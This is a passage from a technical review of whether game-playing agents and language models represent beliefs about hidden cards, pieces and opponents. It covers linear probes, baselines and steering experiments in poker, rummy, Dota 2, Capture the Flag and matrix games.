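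The correlations with reward don't show that the information caused the success. A type of network that remembers better over long gaps would probably do well on both measures, even if much of the remembered information didn't affect its choices.

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a memory can hold less than the belief. In the control problems they study, the best action depends only on the cost gradient, which is how the expected cost would change if the hidden state were slightly different. They trained six types of recurrent network to steady an oscillating system that the networks could only partly observe. When the networks were trained on reward alone, linear probes recovered the true state well, explaining between 81% and 96% of its variance. But in five of the six types, the probes recovered the cost gradient no more accurately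 than a linear formula could from the true state. So the memories seem to have held mainly an estimate of the state, although in theory they could have held something more specialised. The probes did not test whether the networks also represented uncertainty about the state.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared trained networks with ideal Bayesian agents on prediction tasks and on *bandit* tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. They found that each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

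None of these tasks has an opponent. The rules of a maze stay the same throughout training, so the network only has to learn one correct way to update its beliefs. In self-play, the opponent keeps changing as the agent improves, so the correct update keeps changing too.

### Belief geometry in transformers

Shai and colleagues looked for beliefs in small transformers trained only to predict the next symbol. The symbols come from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For one such process, the correct beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal.

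A linear probe on the transformer's 64 activations reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. The fractal still appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe no longer reproduced the fractal, so it was not simply forcing the activations into the expected shape.

Another process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which predict the same next symbol. The transformer didn't need to tell those beliefs apart to make its next prediction, but the distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (*R*² = 0.95), and matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). No single layer contained this structure, but a probe that used all the layers together could recover it.

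Even so, a transformer doesn't have to represent beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention one with hand-picked weights that solves the same task perfectly without doing so. In experiments, ordinary training has led to linear representations, so far for processes with three to five hidden states. They expect that a transformer trained on board games would have to compress its beliefs, because the beliefs would have more dimensions than its activations. They did not test whether their transformers use the represented beliefs to make predictions.

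*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same structure in recurrent networks as well as transformers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports it in existing language models, without further training, when their prompt is a sequence of symbols from a hidden Markov model. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that the original experiments don't show that a network would track beliefs in realistic text, because a hidden Markov model generates their whole artificial language.

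In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) study the setting closest to a game. They trained transformers on the outputs of two simple automata, each with its own hidden state, where each automaton's output is the other's next input. They prove that if the hidden states start out independent, an observer needs only a separate belief about each one, rather than a belief over every combination of the two. With three hidden states for each automaton and three possible symbols, this reduces the number of dimensions from 26 to 10. Poker programs save space in the same way when they keep a separate range for each player.

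The transformers learned the compact version. Linear probes recovered the belief about each automaton almost perfectly (*R*² of at least 0.992), in separate parts of the activations. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced one of the two beliefs with the belief from a different sequence, the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the new combination. This did not work for every pair of automata they tried. The transformer also only predicted the automata and never had to choose a move against either.

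## What probes find in trained agents

A few researchers have gone beyond small prediction tasks and trained probes on agents that play full-scale games, but these agents don't seem to include any of the famous programs for poker, Stratego or StarCraft.

### How to train a probe

*Probing* starts after the agent's training ends. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a probe as an auxiliary model that researchers train on a frozen network and that does not affect the network's behavior.

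The agent plays several thousand games. At each decision, the researcher records the network's activations (the numbers its units output) and the true hidden fact. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the fact from the activations in some of the games, and tests it on the others. It's important to split the data by game. Two positions from the same game involve much the same hidden cards, so a probe trained on one could recognise the other.

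The usual choice is a *linear probe*. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the opponent holds a certain card, its prediction is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot m+b)}}$$

where *m* is the list of activations, *w* contains one weight for each of them, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*. A linear probe can add up evidence that the network has already extracted, but it can do little extraction itself. A probe with layers of its own can do more, which makes its successes harder to interpret.

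Poker programs that calculate with explicit ranges need no probe. Anyone with access to the programs can print the two lists that Moravčík and colleagues designed DeepStack to keep, or the six ranges in Pluribus. The neural networks in DeepStack and ReBeL receive ranges as input, so probing them for a range would only recover that input.

### What a probe has to beat

A probe's accuracy means little until we know how well the same fact can be predicted without the network. The easiest baseline to beat is card counting, which uses only the rules. A card that lies face up or in the player's own hand cannot be in the opponent's. A harder baseline is a probe of the same kind trained directly on the network's input.

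Kuhn poker shows how these differ. Suppose the first player follows the equilibrium policy that bets J one time in six and K half the time. The correct probability that the first player holds J is then:

| Second player's card | From the rules alone | After a check | After a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| K | 1/2 | 5/11 | 1 |

Suppose a linear probe is trained on the raw input, which has three numbers for the second player's card and one for whether the opponent bet. The probe has a single weight for the bet, so a bet must shift its log-odds that the opponent has J by the same amount whatever the second player holds. But a bet makes J less likely when the second player has Q, and certain when the second player has K, so no linear probe on this input can get both right. If a linear probe on the activations gets both right, the network must have combined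 the card with the bet.

Combining them does not require learning, though. A layer of nonlinear units with random weights also mixes its inputs, and with enough units a linear probe could fit the whole table. This is presumably how Hennig and colleagues' untrained networks explained 41% of the variance in the correct beliefs. So it is worth probing an untrained copy of the network too.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared their probes of language models with linear predictors that used only the raw game record. The raw record predicted the opponent's action frequencies almost as well as the probe did, but its accuracy was near chance for the opponent's type.

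The problem is worse with flexible probes. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input. A flexible predictor trained on the raw input is a belief network, like the one in Ataraxos.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which concerns probes for grammar in language models. Besides the real task, they trained each probe on random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*. One set of activations predicted parts of speech no better than a random baseline, but with much higher selectivity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), we can't tell whether a probe with low selectivity has exploited spurious features.

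Random labels are probably a less useful check in games than in language. Unlike words, mid-game positions hardly ever recur, so memorised labels don't help a probe with new games. The comparison with the raw input matters more.

Hidden information also limits how accurate a probe can be. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed a chess network for human concepts and traced when and where each one appeared. The input contains everything about a chess position, so a probe could in principle be right every time. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds Q and faces a bet can do no better than guess that the opponent holds K, which is right 75% of the time, so no probe could do better in that situation.

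A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe could not extract the fact from that part of the network. Even when a probe succeeds, the property it has learned to predict may make no difference to the network's own task, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*.

### A rummy player's view of the other hand

The most direct published test for hidden cards uses Indian rummy. Two players each hold 13 cards and try to arrange them all into sequences and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the top card of a face-up pile, which the opponent sees, or an unknown card from the deck, then discards a card face up.

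In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained a network of about 580,000 parameters to play this game. The network has no recurrent memory, so any information about past moves has to come from the input. For each of the 52 cards, the input includes whether the opponent has discarded it and whether they have ever taken it from the face-up pile.

IRumAI first learned to imitate a rule-based program that searches for good plays and tracks the opponent's draws and discards. After further training by reinforcement learning against two weaker programs, it beat the program it had imitated in 53.9% of games.

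At every decision in 6,000 games against three rule-based opponents, Mohan recorded the 256 activations of the last layer shared by the policy and the value estimate. Mohan trained the probe, a single linear layer, on 80% of the games to predict which cards the opponent held, and tested it on the other 20%. Mohan then compared it with a card-counting rule that gives equal probability to every card not known to be elsewhere.

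One measure, AUC, is the chance that a card the opponent holds scores higher than one the opponent doesn't hold, with ties counted as half. The other, top-13 recall, is the share of the opponent's hand that appears among the 13 highest-scoring cards.

| Method | AUC | Top-13 recall | Cards right, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% | 3.2 |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% | 4.8 |
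| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% | 6.1 |

The probe identifies about 1.3 more cards than card counting does. Mohan takes this as evidence that the network has learned to extract information from the opponent's draws and discards, beyond what public information alone can determine. The last part can't be literally true, because the network receives only public information and its own cards. The probe does better than card counting, which is only one rule for using that information and a weak one.

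Card counting, as Mohan describes it, leaves out the best clue to the opponent's hand, which is the cards they take from the face-up pile. If the opponent takes the seven of hearts, both players know where it is until the opponent discards it. But card counting gives the seven no higher probability of being in the opponent's hand than any other unaccounted-for card.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The opponent holds 13 cards, so a recall of 37.3% implies about 35 unaccounted-for cards at a typical decision, since 13/35 is about 37%. Suppose the opponent has taken three cards from the pile and kept them. A rule that tracked those cards would get all three right. It would then pick ten of the other 32 cards at random, and since the opponent holds ten of those 32, it would get about 3.1 right on average. Its total would be 6.1 of 13 cards, or 47%, the same recall as the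 probe's. The rule's AUC would be about 0.78, higher than the probe's. With only one such card, its recall would be 40%.

The result could come almost entirely from the list of pick-ups in the input. A linear probe on the raw input would show whether it does, but Mohan reports neither that nor a probe of an untrained network.

The probe also had an advantage because, unlike the card-counting rule, it was trained on thousands of the opponents' actual hands. If those programs tend to keep low cards, for example, the probe could learn that from the labels rather than from the network.

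It is also unclear how much the policy's training to win contributed. IRumAI began by imitating a program that explicitly tracks draws and discards, and it may have learned to represent them then. Mohan trained another version without the imitation phase, which ended up about as strong. Probing that version would help show how much came from imitation and how much from training to win.

IRumAI may still infer something about the opponent's hand. A player who takes the seven of hearts probably also has other sevens or nearby hearts, and a network could well learn this. A good test would leave the cards the opponent visibly picked up out of the probe's score.

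### A network that completes poker records

Kamel and colleagues argued that a network predicting a record of play must carry a belief about the hidden cards, and they looked for such beliefs in poker. Their network has 87 million parameters and uses the design of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it to fill in missing symbols in written records of more than two million six-player hold'em hands.

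Simple programs generated these hands. Each program estimated its chance of winning by simulation and acted according to a randomly chosen style, which set things like how often it bluffed. The network never played poker, and nothing in its training rewarded winning.

Kamel and colleagues first probed for the type of hand a player had, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time, and a two-layer probe about 98%. The hand type depends only on cards written in the record, so identifying it requires no inference about anything hidden. The gap in accuracy also suggests that the two-layer probe computed part of the answer itself.

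Their test involving uncertainty used *equity*, a hand's chance of winning. They removed every private card from the record except one player's, and trained a two-layer probe to predict that player's equity as estimated by simulations. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimates, explaining about 35% of the variance.

Equity is a much weaker probe target than the opponents' cards. In Kuhn poker, Q has an equity of 1/2 against a random card, but it wins only 1/4 of the time against an opponent who has bet and plays an equilibrium policy. A simulation that dealt the opponent a random card would always return 1/2 for Q, so a probe could match it perfectly even if the network ignored the betting. A probe can show that a network infers something from bets only if the target changes with the bets and the probe's predictions change with it.

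The probe worked best on the first few of the network's 12 layers and worse on later ones. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers keep only what the network needs to predict the next symbol. But we would expect the same pattern if the probe were estimating equity from the player's own cards, which are easiest to read near the input. Kamel and colleagues report no probe of the raw input, which would distinguish these explanations.

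They also found that the activations, plotted in two dimensions, form triangles that look like the belief triangles in Shai and colleagues' experiments. But the colours in these plots show the type of hand a player has, not what the player should believe about other players' hands.

In an appendix to the paper, Kamel and colleagues propose a better test for future work, probing directly for the opponents' ranges. They suggest that a network may store the log-odds between two possibilities along one direction in its activations and add to them as evidence arrives. In equilibrium Kuhn poker, an opening bet triples the odds of K against J, so the stored value should rise by log 3 whatever it was before.

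### Future attacks in Dota 2

Older work on larger games probed recurrent memory. OpenAI Five, which was trained by self-play, played the team game Dota 2 with five LSTMs, one for each character on its team. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small multi-layer networks, called *hidden state decoders*, to predict future events from the LSTMs' memory. These events included "enemy objectives", in which the enemy team destroys one of the agent's buildings.

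The target for each moment depends on how soon the event will happen. If *x*ₜ is 1 when the event is about to occur and 0 otherwise, the target is

$$y_t=\max(\gamma\,y_{t+1},\;x_t),\qquad \gamma=1-\tfrac{1}{900}$$

The target is 1 just before the building falls and gets smaller the further ahead the event is. With steps of about 0.13 seconds, the target is about 0.6 one minute before the fall. Training used 34-second slices of games, so most of these events happened after the slice ended. For those, Raiman and colleagues replaced the unknown future with the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice, much as a value function learns from its own later estimates.

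Decoders for agents from different points in training were tested on 1,000 self-play games. Predictions of the agent's own team's objectives were best around version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of enemy objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. Later agents' memories also allowed correct predictions further in advance.

Comparing versions of the agent partly substitutes for an untrained baseline. The decoders had the same design while the agent changed, so further training evidently made the agent's memory more useful for predicting enemy attacks. This is decent evidence that the LSTMs learned to store something relevant to what the enemy would do.

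A decoder could predict the loss of a building without any information about where unseen enemies are. It could rely on a group of enemies in plain view beside the building, or on signs that the agent's team is losing badly. Without a decoder trained on the observations themselves for comparison, we can't tell how much of the prediction came from memory or from inference about hidden units. In self-play, the enemy also follows the same policy as the agent, so a memory that represents the agent's own plans may already contain much of the information needed to predict the enemy's.

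Raiman and colleagues also ran the decoders on OpenAI Five's matches against OG, the human world champions. In one case, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base until an enemy character arrived to defend it, then stopped predicting the attack. Some predictions were wrong, which Raiman and colleagues attribute partly to incomplete information. They discuss these matches only through examples, so they don't measure how well predictions about the enemy carried over from self-play to matches against people.

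### Flags and teammates out of sight

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. An agent sees only the pixels of its own first-person view, so walls hide most of the map, and it must rely on memory for anything it saw earlier. Its memory consists of two LSTMs that update at different speeds and a separate store of past experience.

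Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each about five moments, from slightly in the past to slightly in the future. For each of the 200 features this produced, they trained a linear probe on the LSTMs' activations in 4.5 million game situations and tested the probe on games not used in its training. They also probed an untrained agent and a weaker agent trained by ordinary self-play.

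The best-known result concerns whether both flags are *stray*, meaning dropped away from their bases. The probe for the main agent had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for the self-play agent. A player usually can't see both flags at once, so the main agent seems to represent things outside its view.

However, every player's screen shows the status of the flags, so the agent can read it from a symbol instead of inferring it. Jaderberg and colleagues' own analysis suggests that the agent does read the symbol. They found a single unit that responds when an opponent holds a flag, and measured which pixels most affected that unit. At first, these were the pixels showing the opponent with the flag. After the opponent had lost the flag and it was back at its base, they were the pixels of the on-screen display.

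Another unit was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. Many units together carried this information early in training, and a single unit did so later. This shows that training to win can produce a clear internal signal for a useful fact that nobody told the agent to represent. But the display may well account for this signal too.

Features about the past, such as whether the agent has seen its teammate recently, come closest to testing memory. Jaderberg and colleagues report that the main agent represented these features particularly well. Representing them requires a record of what was recently in view, but not an estimate of where the teammate is now or what an unseen opponent is probably doing.

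### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have probed AlphaStar, DeepNash, Ataraxos or a self-play poker network for hidden cards, pieces or units. The closest result is probably from Straka and colleagues, who inspected a Generals.io agent's attention, without training a probe, and found a head that seemed to follow the enemy general.

Some networks are designed to learn beliefs. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learn a numerical code for their beliefs, which a second network can decode into a distribution over states. Finding beliefs in these agents would show that the extra belief training worked, but not that a policy develops beliefs when trained only to win.

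The missing experiment looks feasible in all three games:

| Game | Network to probe | Hidden facts | Relevant clues already in the input | Best available reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player hold'em | A self-play policy network | The opponent's two cards | Own cards, face-up cards, bets | The exact posterior |
| Stratego | Ataraxos's move network | The type of each hidden piece | Probabilities for random play, features of how each piece has behaved | Ataraxos's belief network |
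| StarCraft II | AlphaStar's LSTM | Enemy units out of sight | Visible units, last known state of enemy buildings | A network trained on past observations |

Poker is the best place to start because the correct answer can be computed. AlphaHoldem is a suitable network. Murgoci and colleagues say it was trained end to end by self-play against a pool of its strongest past versions, and that it is as good as programs based on CFR. When two copies of such a network play each other, a researcher can feed the opponent's copy each of the 1,225 hands it might hold, record how likely it would be to take the observed action with each one, and apply Bayes' rule to get the probability of each hand. If the opponent has acted six times, this takes 7,350 evaluations of the network, which a graphics processor can do quickly.

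The researcher would then train linear probes on the activations, on the raw input and on an untrained copy. A sensible score is the average number of bits of surprise at the true hand, *L*, rescaled so that card counting gets 0 and the exact posterior gets 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{L_{\text{rules}}-L_{\text{probe}}}{L_{\text{rules}}-L_{\text{exact}}}$$

In Kuhn poker, a player who holds Q and faces a bet has 1 bit of uncertainty about the opponent's card from the rules alone, and 0.81 bits after correctly accounting for the bet. The bet therefore provides only 0.19 bits of information. A probe that reached 0.90 bits would look barely better than card counting, but it would have captured about half of that information. In rummy, a small improvement over card counting may also be a large share of what is possible, but nobody has calculated how well an ideal player could guess the opponent's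 hand.

In Stratego, the exact posterior is infeasible to compute, but the belief network that Sokota and colleagues trained is a strong substitute. It predicts the pieces in sequence, so a researcher would have to average over many sampled boards to get a probability for each piece. The researcher could then compare a probe of the move network with those averages.

The raw-input probe is essential here because the inputs to both Ataraxos and DeepNash already include probabilities for each piece. A probe could identify Bombs accurately just by copying these numbers. The interesting cases are pairs of positions with the same probabilities where the pieces have behaved differently.

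AlphaStar would be the best test of memory, because enemy units disappear from its input when they leave its view. If a probe on the LSTM could count tanks that left view a minute ago, the count could not have come from the current input. But remembering six tanks is easier than inferring that the enemy has probably built three more. To distinguish memory from inference, the comparison probe on raw input would also need the earlier observations. The defogger that Synnaeve and colleagues trained on human games shows that a network can predict unseen units from past observations.

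Another problem with all of these designs is that a probe's output depends on the opponent's policy in the probe's own training data. Suppose a network's activations record only that it holds Q and the opponent bet. A probe trained on games against an equilibrium player will learn to output a 1/4 chance that the opponent holds J, while one trained on games against a player who always bets will output 1/2. The activations are identical in both cases, so the probe's output does not show which policy the network expects from its opponent, or whether it expects any in particular.

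A better test would be to compute the correct beliefs for several assumed opponents, such as the network's final self-play policy, a much earlier version of it, and an unrelated program. Researchers would then train the same kind of probe to recover each set from the same activations. If the network has learned beliefs from self-play, those computed for its recent opponents should be easier to recover than the others, and the gap should be wider than it is when probing the raw input or an untrained copy of the network.

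## Do agents act on the beliefs that probes decode?

Even if a probe recovered the exact posterior from a self-play poker network, the network might not use that posterior to choose its actions. A fact is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations, but the agent *uses* the fact only if the activations that carry it affect what the agent does. To test for use, researchers change the represented belief, leave everything else alone, and see whether the action changes to fit the new belief.

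### Changing a belief

If a program stores an explicit range, we can test whether it acts on its beliefs by editing the stored probabilities. Suppose a Kuhn poker program holds Q, faces a bet, and picks whichever action does best against its stored belief. Raising the stored probability that the opponent holds J from 1/4 to 1/2 should make the program always call, and lowering it to 0 should make it always fold.

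*EpiAgent* (2026) reports a similar edit on a small language model that trains by self-play and writes down a guess about its opponent before it acts. In one of its games, a version of Kuhn poker with five deals, each player has one of four betting styles, and the guess is about the style rather than the card. After training, the experimenters replaced the model's guess with a random style or with the true one:

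| Guess supplied to the model | Average reward in one seat | Average reward in the other seat |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| True | 0.232 | 0.195 |

The order is the same in both seats and in a bargaining game, which suggests that the model acts on what it has written. The sizes of the gaps are less certain because each evaluation run had only 128 games.

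Most networks have no written guess to replace, so researchers have to edit the activations. The usual method, *steering*, adds a multiple of a linear probe's weights *w* to the activations *m*. The log-odds that the probe reads then become

$$w\cdot(m+\alpha w)+b=(w\cdot m+b)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

To raise the probe's output from 1/4 to 1/2, the log-odds must rise from −1.1 to 0, so α must be 1.1/‖*w*‖². This edit is certain to change the probe's output, but the agent's action may stay the same even if the network uses the fact, because later layers may get it from other activations. A very large edit can change the action just by disrupting the network, so a good experiment includes an edit of the same size in a random direction for comparison.

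*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes three levels of evidence. A fact is *weakly decodable* if a probe works on situations like those it was trained on. It is *strongly decodable* if the probe still works, without retraining, after someone alters the input to change the fact. It is *steerable* if editing the activations makes the model act roughly as it would in the altered situation. In poker, a researcher could test strong decodability by replacing an opponent's check with a bet and seeing whether the probe's output moves to the new posterior.

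Another approach, *amnesic probing*, removes the information that a probe has found and measures how behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), this method showed that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from these activations, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

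### Hidden facts in three language models

Sobotka and colleagues have probably come closest to running the full test in games with hidden information. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three language models whose activations anyone can inspect. (The numbers give the size in billions of parameters.) The models received the rules and the play so far as text, and had to answer with an action in three kinds of game:

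| Game | Rules | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game | Two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the payoffs | How often the opponent chooses each action, or which of two types the opponent is |
| Kuhn poker | Three players, 20 cards and up to three betting rounds | An opponent's card |
| The Chameleon | Four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and must blend in | The secret word, or who the chameleon is |

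Linear probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. The experimenters also asked each model to state its guess. The probes were more accurate than the stated guesses on four of five hidden quantities, one of which was the equilibrium of a matrix game. The exception was the secret word, for which the experimenters had no trained probe and instead measured how closely the activations matched the model's internal representation of each candidate word.

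This comparison favours the probes, which learned from hundreds or thousands of games with the answers supplied, while the models had to guess without that practice. A probe could learn, for example, which cards these models tend to bet with. The results are good evidence that the activations contain the information, but weaker evidence that the models "knew" more than they stated.

The comparison with linear predictors trained on the raw game record covers only Llama in the matrix games. Those predictors were near chance for both the equilibrium and the opponent's type, so Llama must have combined the inputs in some way to represent either. There is no such comparison for poker, so the probe for an opponent's card might just be adding up clues from the prompt, such as the model's own card and the bet sizes.

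Beliefs were also less accurate when inferring them took more steps. When the prompt gave one strategy for each type of opponent, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type had different strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.

### Do the beliefs follow Bayes' rule?

To measure how well a model updates its beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues use the *Bayesian coherence coefficient*. Suppose the opponent is of type 1 or type 2 and has just taken action *a*ₜ. The observed update is the change in the log-odds of the decoded belief *b*, and Bayes' rule gives the correct update:

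$$\hat\Delta_t=\log\frac{b_t(1)}{b_t(2)}-\log\frac{b_{t-1}(1)}{b_{t-1}(2)},\qquad \Lambda_t=\log\frac{\pi_1(a_t)}{\pi_2(a_t)}$$

In one of their prompts, type 1 plays A 28% of the time and type 2 plays it 63% of the time. Each A should therefore lower the log-odds of type 1 by 0.81, and each B should raise them by 0.67. If the two types start out equally likely, one A lowers the probability of type 1 to 31%.

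The coefficient is the correlation between observed and correct updates across many games at the same round. It doesn't measure the overall size of the updates, so a model whose beliefs always moved half as far as they should would still score 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the best-fit line, which would be 1/2 for that model.

In poker, the correct update depends on the opponent's policy, and the opponent is another copy of the same language model. The experimenters gave that copy each of the 20 possible cards in turn and recorded how likely it was to take the observed action. The belief should assume the policy measured this way, and the same calculation would give the exact posterior for a self-play poker network.

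In early rounds of the matrix games, Llama's decoded beliefs moved in the right direction and by about the right amount. But coherence declined as play went on. For decoded beliefs, the coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The slope also fell, so the models reacted less and less to new evidence. The beliefs the models stated in words started out less coherent and also got worse.

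Measurement error may explain part of the decline. After many rounds, the correct belief is often close to certainty, where small errors in probability become large errors in log-odds. The difference between 97% and 99% is 1.1 in log-odds, more than the evidence from a single A. Random errors would lower the correlation but not the slope, so the models probably do under-react, unless the probes underestimate confidence when it is close to certainty.

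### Steering the models' beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues then steered each model toward a different belief, such as that its opponent plays A more often or holds a higher card. The target was the set of action probabilities the model gave when that belief was true. They counted steering as a success if it moved the model's probabilities closer to the target, which would happen about half the time by chance.

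Steering succeeded in around 70% of matrix-game trials. In poker, it succeeded close to 50% of the time for gpt-oss, which is about chance. Results in The Chameleon were also at chance, but the steering there used the same poor match to the model's word codes that had performed badly as a probe. The matrix-game result is evidence that these beliefs affect actions, though not reliably.

The poker target is harder to interpret because it reflects a different betting history as well as a different belief. An opponent who holds a higher card bets differently, but steering changes only the model's belief. A model that also responds directly to the bets could therefore miss the target even if it uses its belief correctly.

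### Payoffs the models missed

In the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues also calculated the expected payoff of always choosing the best response to the decoded belief. Playing this way would have raised the model's expected payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play.

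This calculation involves no steering, so it doesn't depend on whether the probe has found the activations that the model uses. However, many of these games require no belief about the opponent. In the example prompt, A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points depending on the opponent's action, while B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. Because the payoffs are random, on average half of the games have one action that is always better. A model that chooses the worse action in one of those games has made a mistake, but it hasn't failed to use a belief about the opponent.

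Some of the lost payoff has a simpler cause, a bias toward the action labelled A. When the best response was labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but when it was labelled B, the probability was much lower. The bias toward A remained when the experimenters listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias and changed the models' actions considerably, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

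The models could also play well without a decodable belief. In the hardest version of the type-guessing task, the prompt gave only the two types' payoffs, so the models would have had to work out each type's strategy themselves. Probes were least accurate here, sometimes close to chance, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have acted directly on the payoffs and the opponent's past actions, without representing the type.

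They define a belief as whatever a linear probe can decode, whether or not the model uses it. They acknowledge that the probe's direction may be only one part of a richer representation that governs the action, and that they can't say where in the network the connection between belief and action fails. The gap between the two seems narrower in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations are not public, they used the beliefs it stated in words. Best responses to those beliefs would have raised payoffs in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

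### Why self-play agents may be different

Language models learn mainly by predicting text. Their activations contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to the current choice, and these three models were not trained to win the games in the experiment. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a similar *knowing-doing gap*. A language model had to calculate scores for a set of options and then choose according to them. Its calculations were correct 89% of the time, but it often failed to act on them.

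Language models can carry beliefs in the text they write as well as in their activations. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss 20B in a maze described in text. They interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence saying its second choice was correct. The model always switched to that action if it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and it switched 62.5% of the time even if it had been at least 95% sure. Steering its activations toward a chosen action worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random edit. The activation edits targeted the action, not a belief about the maze, and Okcu and colleagues caution that their failure doesn't show the model ignores the information.

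In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026) followed a reasoning model through repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They interrupted the reasoning after every sentence to ask the model what kind of opponent it faced and which action it would take. Its belief about the opponent usually settled before its choice of action, which is consistent with the belief guiding the action. But when the opponent played at random, the model identified the opponent's type only 26% of the time and still gave the best action a probability of 87%. The best action against a random opponent is betrayal, which the model also tended to choose when it was unsure.

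Self-play training rewards only winning, which puts more pressure on agents to use the information they represent but doesn't guarantee that they do. A network may contain traces of its input that no later layer uses. In Mohan's rummy agent, the layer that contains decodable information about the opponent's hand also feeds the value estimate, so the information could improve that estimate without affecting the agent's moves.

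The most encouraging evidence comes from a puzzle with no hidden information. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent trained by reward to play Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Probes could decode the agent's plan square by square. Adding the probes' weights to the agent's activations changed both the plan and its later moves in the expected way. So steering can work well in an agent trained to win, although here it changed a plan, not a belief about an opponent.

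Murgoci and colleagues tested whether their poker agent, AlphaExploitem, uses what an opponent did in earlier hands. They hid those hands from the trained agent and changed nothing else. In Leduc hold'em, its winnings against weak players, including ones it hadn't faced in training, fell by about half. The agent evidently uses information about its opponents' habits. But the experiment removed the evidence rather than a belief, so it doesn't show whether the network first estimates the opponent's policy or responds to the earlier hands more directly.

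### Cards, policies and the opponent's beliefs

An agent might represent three things about its opponent. Suppose it holds Q in Kuhn poker and faces a bet. It could represent the opponent's *card*, which is J with probability 1/4 in equilibrium. It could represent the opponent's *policy*, such as betting K three times as often as J. Or it could represent what the opponent *believes* about the agent's card. The policy determines the probability of each card, but not the reverse, because an opponent who bluffs often and one who bluffs rarely can both have J with probability 1/4.

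There is little evidence that agents act on the information about hidden cards that probes decode. Neither Mohan nor *Emergent World Beliefs* tested whether the networks used this information, and steering in poker gave unclear results. There is better evidence that agents use information about the opponent's policy. In the matrix games, probes decoded action frequencies, and steering them usually moved play in the right direction. AlphaExploitem and EpiAgent also both earned more with better information about how the opponent plays.

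The probing evidence about an opponent's beliefs comes from stories, not games. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) probes two language models as they read about a character who may be mistaken. The probes could decode both what was true and what the character believed. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), steering the models along the probes' directions changed their answers to questions about beliefs, but the representation of the character's belief was sensitive to irrelevant changes in wording.

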